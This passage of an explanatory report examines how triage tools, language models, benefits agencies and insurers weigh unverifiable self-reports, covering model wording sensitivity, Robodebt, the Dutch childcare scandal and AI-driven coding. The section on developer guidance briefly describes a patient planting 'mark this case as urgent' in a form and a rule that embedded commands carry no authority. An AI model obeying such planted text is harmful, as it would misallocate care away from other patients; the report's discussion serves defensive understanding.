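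Patients can also overstate their symptoms because they misunderstood the question. Eldh and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Professionals' Experience of a Digital Tool for Patient Exchange*, interviewed staff at five Swedish health centres. One staff member said that many people with colds tick the box for chest pain, then explain that it hurts a little when they cough. In England, the GP magazine Pulse reported that after a rule on online access took effect in October 2025, patients were entering symptoms such as rectal bleeding in boxes meant for administrative requests. A tool that sorted requests by type could put these patients in the wrong queue, even though they had described their symptoms accurately.

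Other patients hold back before they reach a form. *How do primary care consultation dynamics affect the timeliness of cancer diagnosis* (2025) found that people first ask themselves whether a symptom is serious enough to bother a GP. Most of the patients Brenman and colleagues spoke to tried hard to avoid looking like timewasters.

### How little is known about frequency

There is little evidence on how often patients shape what they report. *Patient facing online triage tools and clinician decision-making* (Paule, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies from Britain, Sweden and Spain. Four reported that clinicians gave unnecessary urgent appointments because patients gamed the system, and three reported that patients played down symptoms to avoid emergency services. Two studies reported both, so only five of the 14 mention either behaviour. None measured clinicians' decisions as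 an outcome.

Some of those five studies offer weak evidence. The review counts *Evaluation of a Digital Consultation and Self-Care Advice Tool in Primary Care* (Cowie, Calveley and colleagues, 2018) among the studies that report gaming. Staff at the Scottish practices it evaluated worried that online requests might let people skip the queue, but that is not the same as observing patients exaggerate. The Swedish staff also worried about potential misuse.

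Jones and colleagues read 2,458 feedback forms that asked patients to suggest one improvement to eConsult, and 53 people, about 2%, wrote that they had to lie to avoid the instruction to call 999. This figure can't be used to estimate how many patients lie, because the form didn't ask about lying, and others who lied may have suggested a different improvement. Patients also gave feedback on only about 3% of consultations, and only those who got through the form could give any, which excludes people who gave up or obeyed the warning.

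Not knowing the balance between the two directions is a serious problem for a designer who wants to discount reports. Suppose 30% of patients add two points to a ten-point severity score, 20% take two points off, and the rest report accurately. The average report is then only 0.2 points too high. If the tool takes reports at face value, half of them are wrong by two points, and the average squared error is 0.5 × 2² = 2. Now suppose the designer has heard about exaggeration and subtracts two points from everyone. The exaggerated reports become accurate, but the honest ones are now two points too low and the understated ones four points too low. The average squared error rises to

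0.5 × 2² + 0.2 × 4² = 5.2.

The largest errors now affect patients who were already hiding how ill they were.

### How wording changes a model's advice

A language model can read a patient's own sentences, which may contain details that a tick-box form would miss. But the model's advice may depend on features of the writing that have nothing to do with the illness.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models respond when patients' messages are altered without changing the medical facts. Some versions contained typing errors or extra spaces. Others used hesitant or dramatic language, or changed or removed references to the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4, assessed whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or receive a resource such as a laboratory test. According to MIT News, the models recommended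 managing at home 7 to 9% more often for altered messages, and the increase appeared with all nine kinds of alteration. Colourful language, such as slang or dramatic expressions, had the largest effect. The models also made about 7% more errors for female patients.

Dramatic language may have shifted the advice because models become less reliable when a message doesn't resemble the tidy medical text they were trained on. This is a simpler explanation than that the models marked patients down for exaggerating, since typing errors, which aren't a sign of exaggeration, shifted the advice in the same direction. Gourabathina points out that developers often train and test models on exam questions, then use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

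Whatever the cause, the effect on patients is much as if the model had discounted what they reported. Someone who is frightened, or who writes "I think it might be my heart" because they aren't sure, may get less urgent advice than someone who describes the same symptoms in a more clinical style. Patients can't compensate for this unless they know it happens. The models in the experiment are now old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

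Doubt about a patient can also reach a model through clinicians' notes. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that stigmatising language in these notes skews the decisions of language models that read them. Earlier research by two members of the team, Mary Catherine Beach and Somnath Saha, looked at wording that casts doubt on patients, such as writing that someone "claims" to be in pain. If such wording influences a model, one clinician's disbelief could affect later decisions about the patient, which is one way the testimonial injustice described earlier could spread through software.

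Friends and relatives can influence the advice too. In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, which InSight+ (2026) describes as its first independent safety evaluation. The researchers wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine and presented each in 16 versions, producing 960 responses. In some versions, a friend or relative played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the odds of a changed recommendation about 12 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), but even the lower end is a large effect.

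A relative's opinion can be evidence, since they can see the patient and the chatbot can't, so some change in the advice may be reasonable. But making the advice less urgent is risky, because the chatbot, ChatGPT Health, missed over half of the emergencies (Pulse, 2026). It generally recognised textbook cases such as strokes, but it told some patients with dangerous complications of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. ChatGPT Health is a consumer product, not the NHS's triage tool, which could do better or worse.

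Patients also leave things out by accident. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public used chatbots to decide what was wrong in a written medical scenario and what to do about it. When given the full scenario, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group without them. Participants often gave too little information, and slight changes in emphasis or wording frequently led to very different advice. These participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating or hiding anything, so a triage tool that only guarded against dishonesty would miss much of the problem.

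None of these experiments tests whether a model gives a report less weight because the patient may be exaggerating. A direct test would keep the symptoms the same and vary only the reasons to suspect exaggeration. For example, researchers could tell the model in half of the cases that urgent appointments are scarce and that patients often overstate their pain. If the model recommended less urgent care in those cases, it would be discounting the reports. The test should include some patients who had understated their symptoms, and should record whether the model asked any questions before deciding.

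### What developers tell their models about unverified claims

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both cover claims that a model can't check. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Claude should refuse if the possible harm is grave enough, even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but it can help when the harm is small or the benefit large, even if most senders have bad motives. The constitution also warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

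The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to start by assuming good intentions. When a request is unclear, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user. Under the Model Spec, commands inside documents or other outside material have no authority. A clinic that passed its forms to the model as documents would therefore have some protection against a patient who wrote "mark this case as urgent", but the rule gives the model no reason to doubt the symptoms on the form.

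Much of this guidance is meant for people who make false claims to get dangerous help, such as someone pretending to be a nurse to learn a drug's lethal dose. In triage, a false claim gets someone an appointment and harms whoever would otherwise have had it. Imagining all the possible senders still works well for the most serious symptoms. Of a thousand people who report crushing chest pain, some will be exaggerating, but assessing all of them urgently may still be the best policy. This method works less well for a moderate pain score, because the right answer depends on how many appointments are left and who else is waiting. It also doesn't account for how people may change what they report once they learn about a policy.

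The model's role also matters. Someone who asks a consumer chatbot about a headache usually wants accurate advice and gains nothing by exaggerating, so trusting them is a sensible default. In a clinic's triage tool, the same model would help decide between that person and other patients. Anthropic's constitution lets businesses restrict what Claude does for their users, but Claude should always tell people what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. A clinic could have Claude ration routine appointments, but Claude should still mention emergency care to someone describing stroke symptoms. Neither document gives a formula for how much weight to give a reported symptom.

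### Missed emergencies and wasted appointments

The case for believing patients in triage rests largely on the difference between the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a patient's problem is urgent, given everything they have reported. Count an unnecessary appointment as a loss of 1 and a missed emergency as a loss of *L*. Seeing the patient is the better choice if

*p* × *L* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/(1 + *L*).

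If a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, the clinic should see anyone with more than a 1% chance of being urgent. Suspicion that a patient is exaggerating should therefore change the decision only when it is extreme. Even if nine out of ten people who reported a symptom were exaggerating and only the tenth had an emergency, the chance of an emergency would be 10%, ten times the threshold.

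This argument is weaker when appointments are scarce, because giving one patient an unnecessary appointment may mean missing another patient's emergency. Suppose two patients want the last appointment. If a missed emergency would be equally bad for either, the clinic should choose whoever is more likely to be urgent. Discounting patients' reports could then save some urgent patients if it made the estimates of urgency more accurate, even if it harmed others. The greater harm of a missed emergency is a strong reason to give doubtful cases something less scarce than an appointment, such as another question or a call from a nurse, but it doesn't settle who should get the last appointment.

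Extreme caution has another drawback that the formula leaves out. If a tool sends everyone above a 1% risk to an emergency department, about 99 of every 100 people at the threshold will not have an emergency. Some of them will learn to answer differently next time, as eConsult's users did. Making a tool more cautious could therefore cause it to miss more emergencies, because patients would stop reporting the symptoms that trigger the warning.

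Clinics also find out about false alarms more easily than false reassurance. A doctor notices when an "urgent" patient turns out to have a cold, but someone whom a tool wrongly reassures may go to hospital days later or never come back. In a British survey of more than 2,000 people, 15% had asked a chatbot about a health problem instead of arranging to see a GP, and about a fifth of those decided against a consultation after getting its advice (Pharmacy Business, 2026). Many of them may have been right, but a GP practice would have no record of those who were wrong. Its records would contain many cases of exaggeration and very few of false reassurance, so a tool retrained only on them could learn to discount patients' reports more than it should.

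### Asking, measuring and passing the case on

The Swedish patients who ticked "chest pain" because of a cough show why asking a further question can work better than discounting their reports. Suppose 100 people tick the box and five of them have an emergency. As before, an unnecessary urgent assessment counts as a loss of 1 and a missed emergency as a loss of 100. A follow-up question takes each patient a little time, which counts as a loss of, say, 0.05. It correctly identifies 80 of the 95 harmless cases, but wrongly clears one emergency in 20.

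| Response to "chest pain" | Unnecessary urgent assessments | Emergencies missed, on average | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess everyone urgently | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Treat all the reports as exaggerated | 0 | 5 | 500 |
| Ask a further question | 15 | 0.25 | 45 |

The figures are invented, but they show that the choice depends on how often the question wrongly clears an emergency. If it clears a fraction *f* of emergencies, the total loss from asking is 20 + 500*f*, and asking is better than assessing everyone only while *f* is below 15%. Patients who are determined to avoid an ambulance could push *f* above that level, especially if the question gives away the safe answer. "Does it only hurt when you cough?" invites them to say yes, so it is better to ask "When does it hurt?", which makes the safe answer harder to guess and gives the clinic more information.

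Clinicians already make up for poor questions by asking follow-up questions. *Patient safety practices in an innovative digital landscape* (2026) reports interviews with ten staff at a Swedish online clinic that had tried three digital questionnaires, one of them driven by AI. The staff found that patients interpreted fixed questions in different ways, so they asked again by video and rephrased anything a patient hadn't understood. Many online systems make this difficult. In the practices that Brenman and colleagues observed, patients couldn't reply to a triage decision through the same channel unless the doctor allowed it. A language model could ask follow-up questions immediately and at little cost, but it would need to ask about the right things.

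A temperature, a blood pressure reading or a photograph of a rash can help when a patient's description doesn't. Swedish staff told Eldh and colleagues that photographs made triage safer and quicker. But patients at home may not own a blood pressure monitor, and they can mistype or invent a reading. A normal result can also mislead, since some heart attacks leave the pulse unchanged, and no home device measures pain. A tool should therefore treat a missing measurement as missing information, not as a sign that the patient is hiding something.

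The remaining option is to pass the case to a clinician, who can hear a patient's breathing or notice confusion over the phone. This is the best response to a dangerous symptom that questions haven't explained, but it takes up clinicians' limited time. At one of the practices in Brenman and colleagues' study, a triage doctor could handle more than 300 requests in a day, which over ten hours leaves less than two minutes for each.

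Even a check that exposes exaggeration may not discourage it. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* (2025) describes South African patients who complained of collapse or chest pain to get a higher priority. Doctors usually realised that the complaints didn't match the patients' conditions, but by then the patients had jumped the queue, and the doctors found it easier to treat them than to argue. A clinic could send such patients back to their original place in the queue when it is safe, but it would have to be sure that they had exaggerated and not misunderstood the question.

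A triage tool should show clinicians the patient's original words, along with the model's questions and the patient's answers. Staff at the Swedish online clinic sometimes couldn't tell which words in a summary came from the patient and which came from the system. If a model has already discounted a report, a clinician who sees only the adjusted score may discount it again. An honest pain score of 8 could become a 6 in the summary, and a doctor who expects exaggeration could then treat it as a 4. If the model flags a report as doubtful, the flag should appear separately, with the evidence for it.

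## Benefits: what happens when agencies doubt claimants

A benefits agency has to protect public money and give each claimant a fair hearing. These duties are hardest to reconcile when a claim rests on pain or fatigue. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 16-3p* (2016) is a ruling on how staff should weigh such symptoms when they decide US disability claims.

### Weighing symptoms without judging character

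The ruling replaced the Social Security Administration's *SSR 96-7p*, which had adjudicators assess the credibility of claimants' statements about their symptoms. The agency dropped the word "credibility" after advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies make decisions. The word did not appear in the agency's regulations, and the agency wanted to make clear that weighing symptoms is not an examination of someone's character. Adjudicators should now ask whether the evidence supports the symptoms a claimant reports, rather than whether the claimant is a truthful person.

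Adjudicators assess a reported symptom in two steps. First they look for medical evidence of a condition that could reasonably be expected to produce the symptom. Severity doesn't matter yet, so a claimant with extreme knee pain passes this step even if an X-ray shows only mild wear. Then they consider how far the symptom limits the person's ability to work, using the whole file, which can include daily activities, medication, relatives' observations and what the claimant said in earlier claims. If someone says they have barely walked for a year, a lack of muscle wasting may count against them. But adjudicators can't disregard a claimant's account solely because test results don't match the severity it describes.

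The ruling also limits what adjudicators can infer from inconsistencies. A claimant's accounts may differ because the symptoms vary. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may be unable to afford one, or may find the side effects of treatment worse than the illness. Adjudicators must consider such reasons before counting a lack of treatment against a claimant. In each decision, they must also give specific reasons for the weight they place on the symptoms.

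Since findings must rest on evidence in the claimant's own file, an adjudicator could not subtract two points from every pain score because people exaggerate. But the ruling doesn't tell staff to believe claimants unless something contradicts them. An honest person in severe pain fails at the first step if no medical finding could explain the pain. The agency can send claimants for an examination, which helps people who lack records but not people whose illness an examination doesn't detect.

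The change of wording may have had little effect on who wins. The underlying regulations stayed the same, and an adjudicator who once wrote "not credible" can now write "not consistent with the evidence". The new phrase is at least easier to challenge than a judgement of character, because a claimant can point to evidence in the file.

The ruling appears to still be in force. The Social Security Administration's *Titles II and XVI* (2016), the notice that introduced the ruling, keeps it in effect until the agency publishes a rescission or replacement. The agency's operating manual still applied the two steps in October 2024, and the agency's published copy of the ruling showed no rescission in January 2026.

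### Replacing answers with records

An agency can also avoid asking people about themselves. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has far too little long-term housing for the homeless people who qualify. Until 2020 it ranked them partly with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which asked about self-harm, drug use and risky sex. It then switched to the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a model that makes predictions from government records.

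The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) gives the reasons for replacing the old scores. They depended on people's memory and their willingness to share stigmatising information. Asking for this information during a housing crisis took time, could be traumatising and might produce inaccurate answers. The county's stated concern was therefore more about people holding back than exaggerating. Discounting the answers would not have helped an applicant who was too ashamed to mention an addiction.

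The model uses records including jail stays, health care, child welfare and past homelessness, but it does not use race. It estimates the risk of four harms over the next year if the person stays homeless, and combines these risks into a score from 1 to 10. Staff make the final referral. The county measures a tool's accuracy by comparing random pairs of people, one who later suffers a harm and one who doesn't. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the tool ranks the person who suffers the harm higher, so guessing would score 50%.

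| Harm within a year | Records, after a 2025 update | Old questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health inpatient stay | 71% | 59% |
| Jail booking | 72% | 57% |
| Four or more emergency department visits | 66% | 57% |
| Further homelessness | 68% | 52% |

Records clearly predicted better than the old questionnaire, but only for the harms the county had chosen to predict. The records-based tool the county used before the update scored 54% for further homelessness, little better than guessing. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that this version did not effectively prioritise the people at highest risk of homelessness. Future homelessness now makes up half of the tool's score.

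Self-reports can also be useful despite the old questionnaire's poor results. When someone's records are too thin, staff use a shorter questionnaire, built from the old questions that best predicted harm. For the three harms other than homelessness, it scores between 70% and 78%, which the county describes as slightly below its record-based tool in a separate comparison. Its developers used answers from when the old questionnaire helped decide who got housing, so people already had a reason to shape what they said. Choosing and weighting the questions better seems to have recovered much of the accuracy, although the short version scores only 55% for further homelessness.

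In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to single adults after the switch. The county had expected to lack enough records in about 5% of cases, but staff used the short questionnaire in 399 of 2,219 assessments, or 18%. Some of those people had enough records but had recently moved to the county or were fleeing abuse, and staff sometimes disagreed with the score. When a person has both scores, the higher one counts. This protects people whose records understate their need but also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

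The old questionnaire tended to give white applicants higher scores than Black applicants, while the record-based scores were similar for both groups. But the gap in who got help remained. Before the switch, 17.6% of assessments of white applicants and 14.5% of assessments of Black applicants led to enrolment with a housing provider. Afterwards, the figures were 23.3% and 19.5%.

The remaining gap came mainly from people assessed with the short questionnaire, among whom the rates were 30.0% and 15.4%. Staff used it about twice as often for white applicants, whose records tended to contain less information. Cheng and colleagues caution that this group was small and that differences in eligibility, such as long-term homelessness, explain part of the gap. One of the study's four authors led the tool's development.

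### People the records miss

A record of service use shows need only if people use services. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people about a county housing tool. They use a pseudonym for the tool, but their description matches Allegheny's. Twelve of the people interviewed had been homeless, and the others were county workers or charity staff.

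Several said the records missed people who avoid hospitals and public agencies because of bad experiences there. Other people may have no records because they are newly homeless or use free clinics that don't keep any. One county worker said "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need", and described someone who visits an emergency department every week, then moves into a tent and stops going. That person's health has probably got worse, but the records show fewer visits. Another worker had tried to get help for a man with schizophrenia who scored 3 out of 10 after spending two years in abandoned houses.

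These interviews don't show how often the tool makes such mistakes, but they do show a kind of mistake that the county's accuracy figures can miss. If someone avoids hospitals both before and after the assessment, the model correctly predicts few emergency visits, even if the person is very ill.

People can shape records too. An applicant who learned that hospital visits raise the score could go more often, which would cost the public more than a false answer on a form. Staff can also adjust the inputs, as officials did with Colombia's poverty scores. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) cites earlier research in which caseworkers sometimes reassessed clients when a score didn't match their own view of who was vulnerable. One person who had been homeless told Kuo and colleagues that they got in by being "a really good test taker." People can still do this on the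 county's fallback questionnaire, but without it, those with no records would have no way to show their need.

### Robodebt and the averaged payslip

Australia used records to challenge what claimants had already said. Its scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, looked for people who had under-reported their wages while receiving benefits. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The scheme filled the gap by assuming that people earned the same amount in every fortnight:

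assumed fortnightly earnings = earnings for the year ÷ 26.

Suppose someone works full-time for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, then becomes a student and claims a benefit for the other 13, reporting no earnings. The formula spreads the A$26,000 over the year and assumes earnings of A$1,000 in each fortnight. The student seems to have hidden A$13,000, although every report was true. Austaxpolicy describes the similar real case of Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year before claiming a student benefit. Her challenge in the Federal Court led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful.

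According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the benefits agency invited people to show that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded repayment if they failed to do so. Some of the payments dated back to 2010–11, so claimants might need payslips from years earlier.

Robodebt checked claimants' reported income against averaged tax figures, which could not distinguish an honest person with irregular work from someone who had hidden wages. Those figures could have justified asking an employer for payroll records, but the government was wrong to treat the average as proof unless the claimant could disprove it.

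Computers did the matching and averaging, which increased the scheme's scale. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016. But the scheme did not depend on AI, and Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* page lists a manual process among its versions. People decided to rely on averages, to make claimants disprove them, and to go ahead after the social services department had advised that using averages to work out entitlement was unlawful. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

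Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The anti-corruption commission later found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and allowed it to continue. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

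The government has cancelled or refunded the debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies that automate decisions should explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review and make the algorithms available to independent experts. An expert who saw the averaging formula could have found the flaw with a single example. Appeals would have helped less, because claimants would still have had to find old evidence.

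### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software helped choose whom to investigate, but the harshest consequences came from policy. The tax office paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to select applications for staff to examine, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The model applied a group discount when selecting whom to check, so an honest applicant without Dutch nationality was more likely to be investigated.

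The repayments resulted from the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law, not from the model. Parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. The highest administrative court for benefits cases accepted this reading until October 2019. In one investigation, the tax office stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same childminding agency, before it had established what each family had done.

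A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the investigations more fairly, but parents with minor gaps in their paperwork would still have faced ruinous demands. If the tax office had reclaimed only the undocumented part of the benefit, wrongly selecting a parent would have done much less damage.

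In both scandals, the agency made claimants prove their entitlement and imposed large debts on those who couldn't. The cases are strong evidence against treating a mismatch or a missing document as proof of dishonesty. They are weaker evidence about small, openly announced discounts on self-reports, such as a clinic subtracting two points from a pain score, because neither scandal involved one.

### How much misreporting is deliberate

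Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it overpaid 3.3% of its benefit spending, or about £9.5 billion, in the year to March 2025. It attributed about two thirds of the overpayment to fraud (2.2% of spending) and the rest to claimants' mistakes (0.7%) and its own (0.4%). These figures don't support the idea that most claimants cheat, but they don't show that fraud is trivial either.

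However, the department defines fraud broadly, to include cases in which a claimant could reasonably be expected to know that something affected their entitlement, even if nobody has proved intent. The percentages also measure money rather than the share of claimants who are dishonest.

In the United States, SNAP's payment error rate includes mistakes by state agencies as well as by households, and it doesn't separate honest mistakes from deliberate ones. It is often mistaken for a fraud rate. In the 2024 fiscal year it was 10.9%, made up of overpayments worth 9.3% of benefits and underpayments worth 1.7% (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). An agency that discounted every claim because of this figure would penalise some households for its own staff's errors.

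Even a fairly accurate check will mostly flag honest people if few claimants cheat. Suppose 30 claimants in every 1,000 deliberately misreport their income, and a check flags 90% of them along with 10% of everyone else. It flags 27 people who misreported and 97 who didn't, so almost four in five of those flagged were honest. The check is still useful if a flag leads to a phone call or a request to an employer. If a flag automatically stops payments, 97 honest claimants lose income so that the agency can catch 27 dishonest ones.

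### Language models in claims and appeals

Some agencies now want language models to read claims or help decide appeals. In 2024 Nevada approved a contract with Google for a system to draft rulings in unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts and other evidence, with a human referee reviewing each draft. In Britain, *The Guardian* reported in January 2025 that the Department for Work and Pensions was using AI to read claimants' letters and identify vulnerable people who might need help sooner. That system could help someone who wouldn't call themselves vulnerable on a form, but it might overlook people who write about a crisis in flat or unusual language.

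Drafting a ruling carries more risk because the model may influence whom the referee believes. A language model can compare everything a claimant has said over several years and find discrepancies that a busy official would miss. Some will come from false statements, others from a bad week, a badly worded question or a clerk's summary. If a draft opens by calling the claimant inconsistent, the referee may read the rest of the file with that in mind.

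The American ruling on symptoms suggests a better format, in which the draft quotes both statements, gives their dates and lists possible explanations. The referee could then ask the claimant about the discrepancy before deciding how much it matters. Written reasons alone are not enough, because a language model can write plausible ones for either outcome. Agencies could test the model as researchers tested triage advice, by altering only the claimant's spelling and checking whether the draft ruling changes.

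## Insurance: claims, coding and automated review

Patients usually write little of their own health insurance claims. A doctor or hospital describes the illness, chooses the billing codes and receives the payment, and the insurer generally saves whatever it refuses to pay. Each side therefore has a financial reason to see the same patient differently, and both now have software to help.

### Doctors who bent the rules for patients

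Doctors were shaping insurance claims long before they had AI. *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (Wynia and colleagues, 2000) surveyed a random national sample of American doctors. Of the 720 who took part, 39% said that in the past year they had manipulated an insurer's rules to get a patient covered. According to Relias Media's *Study*, 28% had exaggerated a patient's condition to prevent an early discharge, 24% had changed an official diagnosis, and 10% had recorded signs or symptoms the patient did not have.

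California Healthline's *One-Third Lie to Insurers to Help Patients* reports that 37% of the doctors had been asked by patients at least "sometimes" to mislead insurers, and that 29% thought gaming the system was necessary to provide good care. Relias Media's *Reports From The Field* adds that doctors were more likely to use the tactics if they felt pressed for time or if more than a quarter of their patients were on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

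Doctors seem to have been more willing to deceive insurers when the need was serious. *Lying for patients* (Freeman, Rathore and colleagues, 1999) presented another group of doctors with six cases of varying severity. More than half approved of deceiving the insurer to get a patient heart bypass surgery, but hardly any did for a cosmetic nose operation. Both surveys relied on doctors to admit to deception, so the true rates may have been higher. Many of these doctors would presumably have called the deception self-defence against wrongful refusals.

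### AI notes and more expensive visits

American insurers pay for most doctor visits by level, which depends on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. AI scribes listen to the appointment and draft the notes, and other tools suggest billing codes. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, the GAO, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

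An AI scribe can raise the bill without exaggerating anything, because doctors who write their notes hours later forget some of what they discussed and don't bill for it. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, a manager at Riverside Health, a hospital group, gives this explanation for its higher billing codes. Scribes also save doctors time, so they can see more patients. Advisory Board's *Daily Briefing* (2026) cites a University of California study in which doctors who used a scribe brought in about $3,000 more a year, but that figure doesn't separate higher codes from extra visits.

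Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. The analysis had no comparison group, few doctors used AI scribes for much of that period, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021. Trilliant, an analytics company, had already found billing levels rising in doctors' offices generally, so AI may explain only a small part of the increase.

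Insurers blame AI more directly. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a group of American insurers, estimates that AI-assisted coding by hospitals helped add $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after bowel surgery, which move a patient into a higher-paying category. The insurers found no matching change in care. Blue Health Intelligence, a data company linked to the same insurers, gives a larger estimate of $2.3 billion, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*.

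Hospitals have the opposite interest. The American Hospital Association calls the accusations unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and points out that insurers shape records too. Medicare pays private plans more for sicker members, and its advisory commission reported in 2025 that inflated coding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to those plans. Some companies that sell billing tools blame the billing system itself, LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

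Claims data alone can't settle the dispute, because better records and false ones can look the same. Suppose 100 mothers have anaemia after giving birth, but only 40 need treatment. Doctors used to record the condition only for those 40. An AI tool that reads the laboratory results now records it for all 100. The insurer sees 60 extra diagnoses and no extra treatment, as it would if the hospital had invented the diagnoses. Comparing the codes with the laboratory results would show which had happened.

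Even if every diagnosis is correct, the insurer may be overpaying. Suppose it pays $1,000 per case on the assumption that the hospital treats the condition. If the hospital starts recording all 100 cases instead of only the 40 it treats, the insurer's bill rises from $40,000 to $100,000 for the same care. The insurer could bring the bill back to $40,000 by cutting the rate to $400. But a hospital that still recorded only its 40 treated cases would then receive $16,000 instead of $40,000, even though its care and coding had not changed.

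Medicare already applies a uniform cut of this kind to private plans. By law, it must reduce their risk scores, which measure how sick their members are, by at least 5.9% to account for differences in coding. A plan that records diagnoses no more aggressively than traditional Medicare takes the same cut as one that searches for every possible code.

### Paying for a lower level than the doctor billed

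Some insurers respond by downcoding, which means changing a claim's code to one that pays less. This is the closest real equivalent to the clinic that subtracts two points from a pain score. In October 2025, Cigna introduced such a policy, aimed at doctors who billed high-level visits more often than their peers. If the claim didn't seem to support the level billed, Cigna paid for the level below. According to the American College of Radiology's *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions*, a doctor who disagreed could send the medical notes, then appeal if Cigna stood by its decision.

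The American Medical Association (2025), which represents doctors, objected that Cigna had not said which details would trigger a cut. The association thought Cigna was using the diagnosis to guess how difficult the visit had been. A diagnosis can be a poor guide to difficulty, because a doctor may do a lot of work to establish that alarming symptoms have a harmless cause. Doctors also had to fax their evidence.

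Cigna expected the policy to affect about 3% of doctors and other providers in its network, and later put the figure at about 1% of doctors. It can release providers from the programme after reviewing their claims, according to the Indiana State Medical Association's *Cigna launches new reimbursement policy*. This is much narrower than applying a discount to everyone, but comparing doctors with their peers could still pick out the wrong ones. A specialist who sees unusually complicated patients would stand out, while a rise in everyone's codes caused by AI scribes would not show up in the comparison.

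Doctors who code accurately may also find that appealing isn't worth it. Trilliant gives, as an example, a difference of $10 to $40 between adjacent levels. Suppose an insurer wrongly cuts 100 of a doctor's claims by $40 each, and contesting one claim takes $50 of staff time. The doctor would lose $10 on each appeal even if it succeeded, so it makes sense to give up the $4,000. If the doctor could contest all 100 claims together for $1,000, a successful appeal would gain $3,000. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the cuts were right.

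The policy also gives doctors reasons to misreport in both directions. A doctor who expects a one-level cut could bill a level 4 visit as level 5 and receive the correct payment. Another might bill some level 4 visits as level 3 to avoid standing out.

Other insurers have similar policies. *Growing trend of downcoding among commercial payers*, from the sleep doctors' body AASM, lists eleven more health plans with active or proposed programmes. In *What To Know About Payers' Downcoding Procedures*, Krueger and Benedict (2026) describe a variant at Aetna, which automatically approves some hospital admissions but pays the lower rate for observation stays, so the hospital avoids a refusal but still has to dispute the payment.

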